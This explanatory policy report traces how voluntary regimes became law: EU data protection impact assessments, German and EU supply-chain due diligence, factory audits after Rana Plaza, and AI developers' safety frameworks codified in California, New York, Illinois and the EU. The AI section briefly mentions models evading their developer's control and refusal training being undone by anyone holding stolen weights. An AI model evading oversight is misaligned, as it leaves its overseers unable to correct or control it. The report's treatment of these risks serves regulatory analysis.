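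As the bill advanced, it became easier for organisations to avoid consulting the people affected. The Commission's 2012 proposal would have required organisations to seek those people's views, subject to protection for commercial interests and security. The final text added the qualification "where appropriate". Under the guidelines, an organisation that doesn't consult people should document why, and one acceptable reason is that doing so would reveal its business plans. The RFID method had contained a very similar qualification, but legislators might have added theirs without knowing of it.

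Publishing the assessment remained voluntary. The guidelines recommend publishing at least a summary, but the published version can be just a statement that an assessment took place. Organisations can legitimately withhold details that could expose security weaknesses or trade secrets, but that does not explain why the law doesn't require them to publish an edited summary. British Columbia had kept a database of summaries since 1998, and US law already required agencies to publish their assessments where practicable.

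The duty to consult the regulator also depends on self-assessment, because it applies only if the organisation itself concludes that a high risk remains despite its safeguards. The organisation then has to hand over the whole assessment and wait for the regulator, which may ban the project. Otherwise it can go ahead without telling the regulator. An organisation that wants to avoid consultation therefore has a reason to rate its safeguards generously. The threat of a fine for a badly done assessment discourages this, but only if the regulator has some reason to ask for the assessment.

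Article 35 is stricter than the handbooks but less clearly an improvement on the 1995 directive that preceded it. Under the directive, a regulator or an in-house data protection official examined certain risky uses of data before they began, and organisations generally had to notify the regulator of their data processing. The GDPR dropped the general duty to notify and relied on organisations' self-assessments to identify the serious cases. Clarke had found the advance checks "very patchy" across some 17 countries, so the directive may have offered more outside scrutiny on paper than in practice.

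### How organisations carry out assessments

Zarrabi, Wagner and Boiten (2023), in *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment*, compared assessors' views before and after the GDPR took effect. They held group discussions with 16 privacy professionals in January 2018 and put the same questions to a group of ten in November 2019. The second group included six consultants, two data protection officers (who oversee an organisation's compliance) and two academics. Some people attended both events.

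Participants in 2019 thought the law had raised awareness of the need for data protection more than awareness of what it required people to do. They found templates useful mainly for demonstrating compliance. The need for a process rather than a template was a theme of the discussions in 2018 but not in 2019. Participants in both years struggled to quantify harm to privacy and complained that assessments lacked transparency, particularly because organisations did not have to publish them.

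The discussions had shifted from privacy towards data protection, which is narrower. One consultant said, "I'm not necessarily there to protect the privacy of the individuals". Zarrabi and colleagues also cite Dutch interviews with data protection officers, whose accounts suggested that assessments focused on harm to the business instead of people's rights. That fits Waldman's argument that compliance work can displace the protection it is meant to provide. Still, with so few participants, a theme may be missing only because nobody happened to raise it.

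*Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (Hansen, Runge and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent figures. Researchers at the University of Oslo, Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research and Karlstad University used professional networks and social media to survey people who had worked on DPIAs. They contacted them in March 2025 and received 29 usable responses. Of the respondents, 38% were data protection officers and 62% worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees.

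About 90% of respondents used text templates. When asked about specific tools, 55% named one their own organisation had developed, and only 17% used a template from elsewhere without adapting it. Two used specialist software, and one reported using AI. Teams were often small, with 45% having two to four people. More than four-fifths included a data protection officer, but only five respondents (17%) reported including a representative of the people affected.

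The last figure probably understates consultation, because an organisation can survey its customers without putting one on the team. But the sample may make DPIA practice in general look better than it is. People who answer a survey about DPIAs through a professional network probably take them more seriously than most, and small firms with no privacy staff would rarely have heard about the survey.

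The legal trigger seems to be filtering projects. In the survey, 45% of respondents went on to a full assessment for roughly a quarter of the projects they screened, and only 7% did so every time. Clarke's fear that every project would get a full assessment has not come true in these organisations. But the figures don't show whether the organisations screened out the right projects, and Hansen and colleagues note that published assessments are hard to find. Outsiders therefore have little chance to check.

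Neither study measured whether assessments led organisations to change their projects, or whether people suffered less harm as a result. There is good evidence that Article 35 made assessment a routine task in many large organisations, but much less evidence that it improved the quality of assessments.

### Changes to the rules since 2025

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending Article 35 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. National regulators currently publish separate lists of uses that need a DPIA. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would require the European Data Protection Board, which succeeded the Article 29 Working Party, to prepare EU-wide lists of uses that do and do not need one. The Board would also write a common template and method.

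The EU's privacy regulators supported common lists and templates in a joint opinion in February 2026, according to the presentation *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The legal news site Lexgo adds that the regulators want the Board, rather than the Commission, to have the final say. Member state governments were still negotiating in May, when the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out a revised compromise.

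Under a common method, regulators would do the drafting that the Commission once asked the RFID and energy industries to do. This would make assessments easier to compare and help small firms that cannot design their own method. But requiring every organisation to fill in the same form could make them even more likely to treat filling it in as the whole task.

Britain kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, including the duty to carry out data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). A bill introduced under the previous Conservative government would have replaced DPIAs with a lighter "assessment of high risk processing", but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on automated decisions but kept the DPIA duty.

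California's privacy agency has gone further than the EU in one respect, by requiring businesses to report on their assessments even if they find no serious risk. Its regulations, which took effect in January 2026, require larger businesses and data traders to assess activities such as selling personal information, handling sensitive data, or using automated technology for significant decisions like hiring and lending. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess activities that were already under way. By April 2028 they must send the agency summary information about their completed assessments, confirmed by a senior manager. If the agency or the state's attorney general asks for a full report, they must supply it within 30 days.

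Consulting people outside the business is optional in California too, and businesses don't have to publish their assessments. An earlier draft of the regulations would have prohibited a business from processing personal information if the risks to consumers' privacy outweighed the benefits. The final version describes restricting or prohibiting such processing as the "goal" of an assessment.

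## Did the failure of voluntary supply-chain checks produce stronger law?

In 2018 Germany's governing parties agreed to legislate if a review found that too few companies were voluntarily checking their supply chains for human rights abuses. It did, and parliament passed a supply chain law in 2021. Governments rarely announce in advance what would count as the failure of a voluntary regime, so this case is unusually good evidence that such a failure can produce stronger law. But the law applied to fewer companies than the voluntary plan, and the current governing parties want to cut it back to the minimum that an EU directive requires.

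### A method written by public bodies

Human rights due diligence is a company's continuing work to find, prevent and account for human rights harm in its operations and supply chain. The method comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Harvard political scientist John Ruggie drafted. According to the German Institute for Human Rights, the UN Human Rights Council adopted the principles unanimously in 2011.

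A company that sells shirts, for example, would first adopt a public policy on human rights. It would then work through four steps:

- It looks for harm that its business causes or could cause, and might find that a dye works is exposing workers to toxic chemicals.
- It acts on what it finds, for instance by helping to pay for ventilation.
- It tracks whether the measures work, partly by asking the workers.
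- It tells the public and the people affected what it has done.

The company should also give people a way to complain. What else it should do depends on its connection to the harm. If it causes harm, it should stop and provide a remedy. If it contributes, for example by changing an order so late that the factory forces its staff to work overnight, it should end its own contribution, help with the remedy and press the factory to change. If the harm is linked to its products only through a supplier, it should use its influence, but under the principles it doesn't have to provide the remedy itself.

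The OECD added human rights to its guidelines for multinational companies in 2011. Its 2018 general guidance divides due diligence into six steps: building it into company policy and management, identifying harm, stopping or preventing that harm, tracking the results, communicating, and helping provide a remedy.

Public bodies therefore wrote this method, whereas industry wrote the first drafts of the electricity standards and the RFID assessments. Companies still had some influence. Ruggie consulted them at length, and a UN draft that would have placed human rights duties directly on companies had failed in 2004 after strong business opposition. The 2011 principles created no new legal obligations.

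### Germany's target and surveys

In December 2016, Germany's cabinet adopted a National Action Plan to apply the UN principles. The plan expected companies to have five "core elements" of due diligence: a policy statement, a procedure for finding harm, measures against it, reporting, and a complaints mechanism. According to the Federal Foreign Office's *Final Report of the NAP Monitoring* (2020), the target was for at least half of all companies with more than 500 employees to have these elements in place by 2020. If companies fell short, the government would consider further action, possibly including legislation.

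In their coalition agreement of March 2018, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats promised that if a review in 2020 found voluntary commitment "insufficient", they would legislate in Germany and advocate an EU-wide law.

The Foreign Office hired a consortium led by the audit firm Ernst & Young to measure compliance. The consortium interviewed 30 companies and nine representatives of business, unions and campaign groups in 2018 to help design a questionnaire, then surveyed random samples of companies in 2019 and 2020. *Monitoring*, on the government website CSR in Deutschland, puts the target group at about 7,400 companies. The consortium evaluated around 460 questionnaires in 2019. In 2020 it invited about 2,200 companies and received at least the 365 responses needed for a representative result.

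Companies answered the surveys anonymously online. A company that didn't meet a requirement could explain why, and the consortium accepted good reasons. For example, a company with no significant investments did not have to analyse the risks of investing. The consortium compared the answers with public sources and looked for contradictions, but did not visit companies or verify their procedures. The government published the scoring rules only after the surveys, so that companies could not tailor their answers to them.

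| Share of companies with more than 500 employees | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Met the requirements | 17–19% | 13–17% |
| Fell short but were "on the right track" | 9–12% | 10–12% |
| Had an adequate plan to comply by the end of 2020 | 2–3% | Under 1% |

The ranges come from four ways of weighting the responses. The Foreign Office attributes the apparent fall to the weighting and better data, so the figures don't show that companies got worse. Even if every company in the bottom two rows had counted as a success, the 2020 total would have been at most about 29%.

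Companies had the most trouble with the two central elements of the method. In 2020 only 20 to 25% did enough to identify risks, and about the same share took adequate measures against them. Between 38 and 63% did enough on each of the other three elements. Publishing a policy or opening a complaints line is apparently easier than finding out how a supplier treats its workers.

Companies could choose whether to reply, and those that had ignored the subject were probably less likely to do so, so true compliance may have been even lower. The weighting could correct only for differences that the consortium could observe, such as company size. But the test was demanding because a company had to meet all five elements, and the plan was vague about how far along a supply chain companies had to look. Some may have failed because they misunderstood what the government wanted, in which case they would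 deserve less blame, but the case for clearer rules would be no weaker.

CSR in Deutschland's *Background and development* later put compliance at "about one fifth" when explaining the need for a law. That is higher than the figure from the 2020 survey, which was the one used to judge whether companies had met the target.

### What the Supply Chain Act kept

The German parliament passed the Supply Chain Due Diligence Act in June 2021, and it took effect in January 2023.

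| Feature | Action plan, 2016 | Supply Chain Act, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Nobody, though the government expected it of all companies in Germany | Companies with at least 3,000 employees in Germany from 2023, and at least 1,000 from 2024 |
| Trigger | None; due diligence was to be continuous and suited to the company's size, sector and position in the supply chain | Every year, and whenever risks change significantly |
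| Content | Five core elements, covering every relevant part of the supply chain | Much the same elements, plus some environmental risks, but with full duties only for the company's own business and direct suppliers |
| Who judges | The company; the surveys only produced anonymous totals | The company, then a federal agency, BAFA |
| Who may see it | The public, if the company reported | The public and BAFA, through an annual report |
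| Bad result or breach | No penalty for the company, but a risk of legislation for all | Fines of up to €8 million, or 2% of worldwide turnover for the largest companies, and possible exclusion from public contracts |

As with the American meat rule, what companies were asked to do changed less than the consequences of not doing it. The Act is also management-based law, because it requires adequate effort rather than a particular result.

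The Act was weaker than the plan on distant suppliers. A company has to examine an indirect supplier only if it has "substantiated knowledge" of a possible abuse. A shirt retailer must assess the factory that sews its shirts, but it can leave out the cotton farm until it receives specific evidence of, say, child labour there, which gives it a reason not to ask. The surveys had found that companies often failed because they left out the supply chain beyond their own business, so the Act relaxed the requirement in an area where voluntary practice was weak.

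The Act did not create a new right for victims to claim damages, but it does let trade unions and campaign groups bring a victim's existing claims in a German court.

### Disclosure in Britain and court orders in France

Britain had chosen a much lighter duty in the Modern Slavery Act 2015. Companies that do business in the UK and have a turnover of at least £36 million must publish a yearly statement on what they have done about slavery and trafficking. A company can comply by stating that it has done nothing. If it publishes no statement, the government can ask a court to order one, but the initial failure carries no fine.

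An independent review for the British government estimated in 2019 that over a third of the companies covered by the Modern Slavery Act were not complying, and partly blamed the lack of enforcement and penalties. The Act led thousands of companies to publish statements, but a statement is weak evidence that a company looked hard for forced labour. There is much less evidence that working conditions improved.

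France went further in 2017 by requiring its largest companies, those with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, to publish and carry out a "vigilance plan". The plan must map the risks to people and the environment, assess subsidiaries and regular suppliers, set out preventive measures, and provide a way to report risks. No agency supervises these plans. A union, campaign group or other party with a legitimate interest can give a company three months' notice and then ask a court to order it to comply. Victims can also claim damages if a better plan would have prevented the harm. Parliament had included fines, but the Constitutional Council struck them out because the duties were too vague to justify penalties.

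French courts have examined some plans, but slowly. Campaigners sued the oil company Total in 2019 over a project in Uganda, and a judge dismissed the case on procedural grounds in 2023 without deciding whether the plan was good enough. The first judgment on the substance of a plan came in December 2023, when a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its risk map and its assessment of subcontractors. The French law therefore lets outsiders challenge a superficial assessment, which the British Act does not, but they need the time and money to sue.

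### Did the target cause the German law?

According to the official account, the surveys showed that voluntary commitment was not enough, so the government legislated as promised. The German Institute for Human Rights also calls the action plan the cornerstone of the Act. Ministers began to discuss legislation as soon as the 2020 results arrived, which supports this account.

But some people in government wanted a law before there were any results. A draft from the development ministry leaked in February 2019, months before the first representative survey. In September that year, unions, churches and campaign groups launched a joint campaign for a law, and in December more than 40 companies publicly supported one. Companies that already practised due diligence had an interest in making their competitors pay for it too. Some survey respondents likewise asked for uniform international rules.

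Ten ministries had to agree on the survey method, and their disagreements delayed the 2019 survey by about three months. After the results, the economy ministry opposed the labour and development ministries' plans until they reached a compromise in February 2021, seven months before a federal election. The compromise left out new liability for damages and limited the duties concerning indirect suppliers.

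France had passed its law without a numerical target or a national survey, and Norway did the same in June 2021, so Germany might eventually have legislated without them too. But the three laws are not independent of one another, because all three countries drew on the UN principles and the same international campaign.

The target probably affected whether a law passed, as well as when. The Christian Democrats had accepted a test in writing, and its result made it hard for them to argue that voluntary action was enough. If 55% of companies had passed, the law's supporters could no longer have relied on the coalition's promise, and the reluctant economy ministry seems unlikely to have agreed to a law in that parliament. Missing the target was close to a necessary condition for a law in 2021, but it was not sufficient, because the law also needed a campaign and ministers who would hold their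 coalition partners to the promise.

The target had less influence on what the law required. The five elements came from the UN principles through the action plan, and coalition bargaining decided the rest. The Foreign Office conceded that the surveys provided little information about why companies fell short, which is what someone drafting a better law would most want to know.

The plan may also have delayed the law. Companies had until 2020 to comply, so until then opponents of legislation could reasonably argue for waiting to see the results. If Germany would otherwise have followed France within a year or two, the plan delayed the law before making it easier to pass.

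### Factory audits and Rana Plaza

Companies often hire someone else to check their suppliers. In the German surveys, companies frequently listed audits among their measures for both direct and indirect suppliers. An auditor typically spends one or a few days at a factory, looks at records, interviews workers and compares the findings with a buyer's code of conduct or an industry standard.

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had visited factories in the building in the previous year or so under a European retailers' scheme. The scheme's organisers later said the audits covered working conditions and were not meant to test whether buildings were structurally sound. Large cracks had appeared in the walls the day before the collapse. A bank and shops on the lower floors closed, but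 factory managers ordered their staff back to work.

The audits failed partly because their scope was so narrow that an auditor could have completed the checklist honestly and still missed the danger. But a wider checklist might not have saved the workers, who knew about the cracks but had no union strong enough to help them refuse to enter. Auditors also have a commercial reason to be lenient if the factory or its customer chooses and pays them. In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 people weeks after the factory received a certificate under a respected labour standard.

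After Rana Plaza, more than 200 clothing brands signed a binding agreement with trade unions, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and published their findings, and unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke its commitments. Ordinary audits lacked such specialist inspectors, publicity and sanctions. The Accord was also a private arrangement, so private control alone does not explain why the earlier audits failed.

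The EU had to decide how much weight to give such schemes when it adopted its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2024, which member states must implement through national laws. The current text of *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2026) allows companies to use independent auditors to check whether suppliers are keeping their contractual promises. Companies can also join industry schemes, share those schemes' risk analyses and run complaints procedures through them. But they must first assess whether a scheme is suitable and then monitor whether its measures work, and they can be liable under national law even if they relied on an audit or scheme.

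This gives private schemes a large role but no safe harbour, so an audit certificate from a factory in a building like Rana Plaza would not by itself prove that a buyer had done enough. The Texas AI law, by contrast, gives a defence to companies that follow a recognised framework.

The directive also requires auditors to be "completely independent from the company" and free from conflicts of interest, but it lets companies hire them. When the supplier is a small or medium-sized business, the buyer generally has to pay for the audit. That is fair to the supplier, but it leaves the auditor dependent on the buyer for future work. The European Commission must issue criteria for judging auditors and schemes, and much will depend on how strict these are.

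Entrenchment could still happen in practice. A national regulator with few staff can check certificates much faster than it can investigate factories. If regulators and courts come to treat a certificate as sufficient, private audits will gain the status that the directive does not give them, through legal endogeneity. No company has yet had to comply with the directive, so there is no evidence either way.

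### The EU directive shrinks before it applies

The failure of voluntary checks also helped to justify the EU law. A 2020 study for the Commission found that only about a third of responding companies carried out due diligence covering all human rights and environmental effects. The directive entered into force on 25 July 2024. It was a compromise reached after long and intense negotiations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a group that monitors companies' conduct.

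The Commission reopened that compromise in February 2025. A provisional deal on a narrower version followed on 9 December 2025. Parliament approved it a week later, and member states gave final approval on 24 February 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*). The law firms Eubelius and Clifford Chance (2026) describe several of the changes.

| | Directive as adopted in 2024 | Directive as amended by 2026 |
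|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover |
| If a company cannot prevent serious harm by a supplier | End the relationship as a last resort | Suspend it as a last resort, if the contract's law allows |
| Regular review of the company's measures | At least every year | At least every five years |
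| Victims' claims for damages | An EU-wide liability rule | National law decides who is liable |
| Upper limit on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Deadline for national laws | 26 July 2026 | 26 July 2028 |

Non-EU companies are covered if their turnover in the EU exceeds €1.5 billion. National laws must apply from 26 July 2029, and companies must publish an annual statement starting with financial years that begin in 2030. The amendments also discourage companies from sending questionnaires to business partners with fewer than 5,000 employees, unless they cannot reasonably get the information another way.

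The amended directive still requires companies to look for harm among indirect suppliers, and it has no equivalent of Germany's "substantiated knowledge" test for them. A company first uses available information to find where harm is most likely and most severe, then studies those areas in depth. The directive could therefore be more demanding than the German Act for the few companies it covers.

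The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), which made the final cuts, cites simplification and competitiveness as reasons. It could not have cited experience of how the due diligence duties worked, because no company had yet had to follow them. Canada's government, by contrast, cut back environmental assessment after seventeen years of practice under a statute.

Tightening the directive again may be difficult. Member states generally cannot add to its rules on how companies identify, prevent and end harm, except through more specific laws, such as those on particular products. This is a form of entrenchment, though the standards came from legislators, not an industry code. The thresholds are not among the rules that states are barred from changing, so a country can apparently cover smaller companies. By July 2031 the Commission must report on whether to return to the 1,000-employee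 threshold and whether to cover high-risk sectors.

Germany's governing coalition announced on 2 July 2026 that it would adopt the EU rules "one to one", doing no more than they require. *Reformpaket der Koalition* (van Rinsum, 2026) reports that this would leave about 150 companies covered. Under its own terms, the directive is not a reason to lower existing protection, and campaigners commissioned a legal opinion on what this means for Germany. But the 2026 amendments expressly let states adjust their existing due diligence laws, "in particular their scope", to match the directive.

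The German Act meanwhile remains in force, but enforcement is declining. In September 2025 the government proposed to abolish the annual reporting duty and limit fines to serious breaches, and BAFA soon stopped checking companies' reports. Parliament gave the bill a reading in January 2026 but had not voted on it by 19 August, according to ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck*. BAFA's supply chain department had 101 planned posts, but only 38 people were working on supply chain controls. In an internal letter, the economy ministry welcomed the use of the department's staff for other work.

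In its campaign appeal *JETZT* (Otten, 2026), the environmental group Robin Wood urged supporters in November to write to the justice ministry, which was still deciding how far companies should be liable. Companies no longer covered by the Act would have only the government's voluntary expectations to follow. The 2016 action plan formally expired at the end of 2020, and the German Institute for Human Rights reports that the previous government failed to agree on a new one.

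## How did company AI safety frameworks become law?

AI developers wrote their own safety frameworks, which are policies for testing their most capable models for severe risks and applying safeguards, whereas public bodies wrote the method for supply-chain checks. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Two years later California passed a law requiring the largest developers to have one, and New York and Illinois followed. Canada, by comparison, took about two decades to turn its environmental assessment policy into a statute. The AI laws drew on very little experience, and they let each company decide much of what its framework commits it to.

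### One capability threshold and its safeguards

Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives the example of a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He sets the threshold at the point where the model would give a malicious person with a college education but no relevant expertise a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%.

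A developer whose model reaches that point may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting the advice. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds, so that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. Anyone who has the weights may be able to undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even store it, which probably means pausing development as the threshold approaches.

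The developer also has to work out whether a model has reached the threshold. The ideal experiment would be to give novices the model and some basic equipment and see whether they could make a weapon, but that would be unsafe. Researchers could set similar laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, but that is slow and expensive. When Karnofsky wrote, developers mostly relied on quicker tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does worse on these than a person without AI help is unlikely to give good advice on making weapons, but a high score doesn't show that a model can, so developers learn less from the quick tests as models improve. Some frameworks therefore require safeguards when test results suggest that the threshold is near.

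### From three companies to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. For models at the third level, the company promised strong measures against misuse and enough security that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023 and rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. OpenAI would release only models that rated medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing only those that rated high or lower. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, also set capability levels but did not specify which safeguards each one required, leaving the company to decide case by case.

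The companies had outside help in developing these frameworks. Karnofsky worked with METR, a non-profit that studies how to test AI models, to define such policies and argue for them publicly, and *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) credits METR with a crucial role in popularising them. The UK government was also involved early. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a menu of practices for leading developers, included "responsible capability scaling", another name for the same approach.

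In May 2024 Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the UK government, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in early 2025. Each framework would set out when a severe risk became intolerable and how the company would keep the risk below that point. If safeguards could not do so, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". They could change their approach but had to explain why publicly, according to the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. More organisations joined afterwards, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary texts by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 20 signatories.

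Four companies had published frameworks by September 2024. By November 2025, at least 12 had published or announced one, more than half of them in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The Paris deadline probably helped, though companies also knew by then that laws were coming.

METR's *Common Elements* (2025) identifies nine components in the earliest frameworks and looks for them in later ones. The components include capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on how people can use a model, and conditions for halting its release or further development.

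### The case for treating the frameworks as prototypes

Karnofsky calls these promises "if-then commitments": if a model has a certain capability, then certain safeguards must be in place. He argues that they could serve as prototypes for regulation. Companies would try different tests and safeguards, and regulators could see which ones worked before requiring them. The conditional form might also win over people who disagree about how close the danger is. Someone who thinks a model will never be able to help build a weapon can accept the commitment because, if they are right, it will require little more than testing.

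Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough, because companies would still race towards large commercial opportunities. He thought governments should eventually regulate AI developers more strictly than the developers would regulate themselves. In one possible sequence he sketched, more companies would adopt commitments over one or two years, standards bodies and outside auditors would then get involved, and legislators would act once the practices had matured, perhaps after about two years. In September 2024 he thought it was too early for a law to prescribe particular commitments.

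This argument for strengthening was made by someone who had been privately encouraging companies to adopt the commitments. California's law came only a year later, before there were settled tests to copy or an established profession of AI auditors. The state could require companies to have thresholds, but there was little agreement on what they should be.

### What changed after California's veto

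California had already tried to pass a stricter law. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, along with several other duties that companies strongly opposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, then signed Wiener's SB 53 a year later. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and CSIS describe the main differences between the two bills.

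| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main scope | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of at least $100 million | Models above the same computing threshold, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Before training | Safety protocol, cybersecurity and a way to shut the model down fully | No equivalent duties |
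| Outside check | Annual independent audit | Disclosure of how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of computing, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $10 million under SB 1047 but is $1 million under SB 53. SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to check their customers.

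SB 53 is broader in some ways. It added the danger of a model escaping its developer's control and covers risks from models a company uses internally before releasing them.

Newsom had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 does little to address this objection because it keeps the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold. However, a state department must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions. The veto affected what developers had to do more than which models the law covered.

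After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers and policy experts for recommendations. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) says that their June 2025 *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* called for "targeted interventions" and that Wiener revised SB 53 to follow it more closely. CSIS reports that the experts emphasised transparency, whistleblower protection and third-party testing. The final law includes transparency and whistleblower protection but makes third-party testing optional, so the report seems to have had less influence where companies objected.

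OpenAI, Google and Meta lobbied against even the narrower bill, warning of duplicate reporting and harm to innovation. Anthropic was the only major developer to support it openly. Tran notes that Anthropic already did much of what the law requires. Arco similarly supported gasoline rules that it could meet more easily than its rivals. But OpenAI and Google had frameworks too, so having already done the work does not reliably lead a company to support a law.

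### How a company's promise becomes enforceable

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must address ten topics, including how the company sets and tests for capability thresholds, applies safeguards, secures unreleased weights, uses outside assessors, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its own models internally.

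The law requires companies to consider catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents in which a model contributes materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The law does not set how capable a model must be before it needs safeguards, or how good the safeguards must be. The company decides both, and the state can penalise it for breaking the rules it wrote for itself.

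SB 53 is a form of management-based regulation in which the company writes much of the enforceable standard itself. For example, if a company promises in its framework that an outside team will try to defeat the safeguards before every release, and then skips this once, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. But the company breaks no promise by skipping outside testing if its framework says only that it "may consider" such testing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains legally unclear what counts as breaking a framework.

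A company can change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days if the change is material. This requirement is similar to the Seoul promise to explain changes publicly. The law doesn't require a company to use its existing safety policy as its legal framework, and Anthropic has written a separate document for compliance.

Some duties don't depend on what the framework says. With each new model, a large developer must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its risks or its compliance, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith.

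### New York and Illinois adopt California's text

New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment that made those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendment replaced much of the text with language from California's law.

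The version in New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers the same ten topics as SB 53, but companies must describe "in detail" how they handle them. They have 72 hours to report a serious incident, and fines rise to $3 million after a first violation. The bill also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to administer the law, and developers pay for that office. The office can write rules and consider requiring further reports, so it could demand more disclosure without new legislation. California's law contains no comparable general power.

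New York dropped a stricter law for a weaker one like California's. Most of the large developers had opposed California's law as well, so New York adopted a compromise with the industry, not simply the industry's preferred standard. The change is therefore weaker evidence of entrenchment than it first appears.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as using "the same core regulatory template". The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but doesn't require developers to have a framework or an audit until 1 January 2028. Like New York's law, it allows 72 hours to report a serious incident. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also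 sets the same maximum fines as New York's.

### The EU's Act and Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out the details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign, such as Meta, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. According to METR's July 2026 comparison of all four laws, companies have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026.

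Signatories must write a framework and give it to the AI Office. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the framework should define tiers of risk by measurable capabilities, with at least one tier that no current model has reached. Before selling a model in the EU, the company must also send the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. California asks only for summaries of the assessments and their results.

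Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories also recognise that they will often need to use "at least the state of the art". If one company develops a better test, others may have to adopt it or something as good. SB 53 is looser, since it requires a company to describe how it approaches industry best practice. However, the public may learn less under the Code, because signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

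| Feature | Voluntary frameworks | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Nobody by law; the Seoul signatories promised to | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | In general, developers of models trained on more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Trigger | Whatever the company chose | Release of a new or substantially modified model; internal use as the framework provides | Before sale in the EU, and at set points in the model's life |
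| Content | Usually thresholds, weight security, safeguards and conditions for halting release | The company's approach to ten topics, "in detail" in New York | The Act's four duties; the Code adds risk tiers and reasons for accepting risk |
| Who judges | The company | The company; in Illinois, also an auditor of its compliance from 2028 | The company, usually with outside evaluators under the Code, then the AI Office |
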